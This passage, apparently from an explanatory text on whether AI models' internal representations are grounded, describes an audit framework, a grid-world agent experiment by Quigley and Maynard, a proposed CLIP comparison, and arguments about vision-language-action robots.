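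- **Cause and history:** whether a mechanism contributes to success now, and whether training kept it for that reason
- **Robustness:** how much the meanings shift under specified disturbances
- **Composition:** whether the meaning of a combination follows from its parts, including in new combinations

Under the first item, a linear probe that researchers add to read a model's vectors is part of the measuring instrument, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model itself uses the vectors in the same way.

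Quigley and Maynard tested the framework on a simulated agent that moves around a 10-by-10 plane. Each command pairs a colour with a direction, so "red west" means the point one unit west of the red landmark. There were two colours and four directions, and training left out two of the eight combinations, "red west" and "blue east". The agent's interpretations of all six words were accurate to within 0.1 units, and it carried out seven of the eight commands. It failed only on "red west", missing by 0.58 units when the limit was 0.5. Adding its own interpretations of "red" and "west" would have put it within the limit, so the failure came from how it combined the words.

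When the researchers disabled the mechanism that takes in the direction word, all seven successes disappeared. The mechanism therefore contributes to success, but they still list its history as uncertified because an experiment on a finished agent can't show why training kept it. They also set no pass marks for most of the measurements, so the audit describes the agent without giving an overall verdict.

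The same distinction applies to CLIP. Its training rewards matching images to captions, so a mechanism may have survived training because it helps with matching, not because it helps guide action. Quigley and Maynard propose comparing a contrastively trained system with one that learned by interacting with its environment. Researchers would match the two for accuracy on images and text, give them the same physical task, and measure how much a mechanism contributes to each system's success. They would then repeat the test with misleading caption cues, which no longer indicate the right answer. If the contribution fell from 0.8 to 0.3 in one system and from 0.8 to 0.7 in the other, the first system's mechanism would have depended much more on those cues.

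A robot body doesn't automatically provide grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model doesn't become better able to refer to things in the world just because a separate system turns its commands into movements. They consider vision-language-action models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series, more promising. These models learn from images, language, body positions and actions together, so training can keep internal states because they help the robot act successfully.

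This argument is based on how the models are trained, not on a test of their internal states. To test those states directly, researchers could change the weight of a cup without changing how it looks. They would check whether some internal state tracks the weight once the robot starts to lift the cup, and whether altering that state changes how hard the robot grips. They could then retrain the model on cups that all weigh the same to see whether the state still develops.
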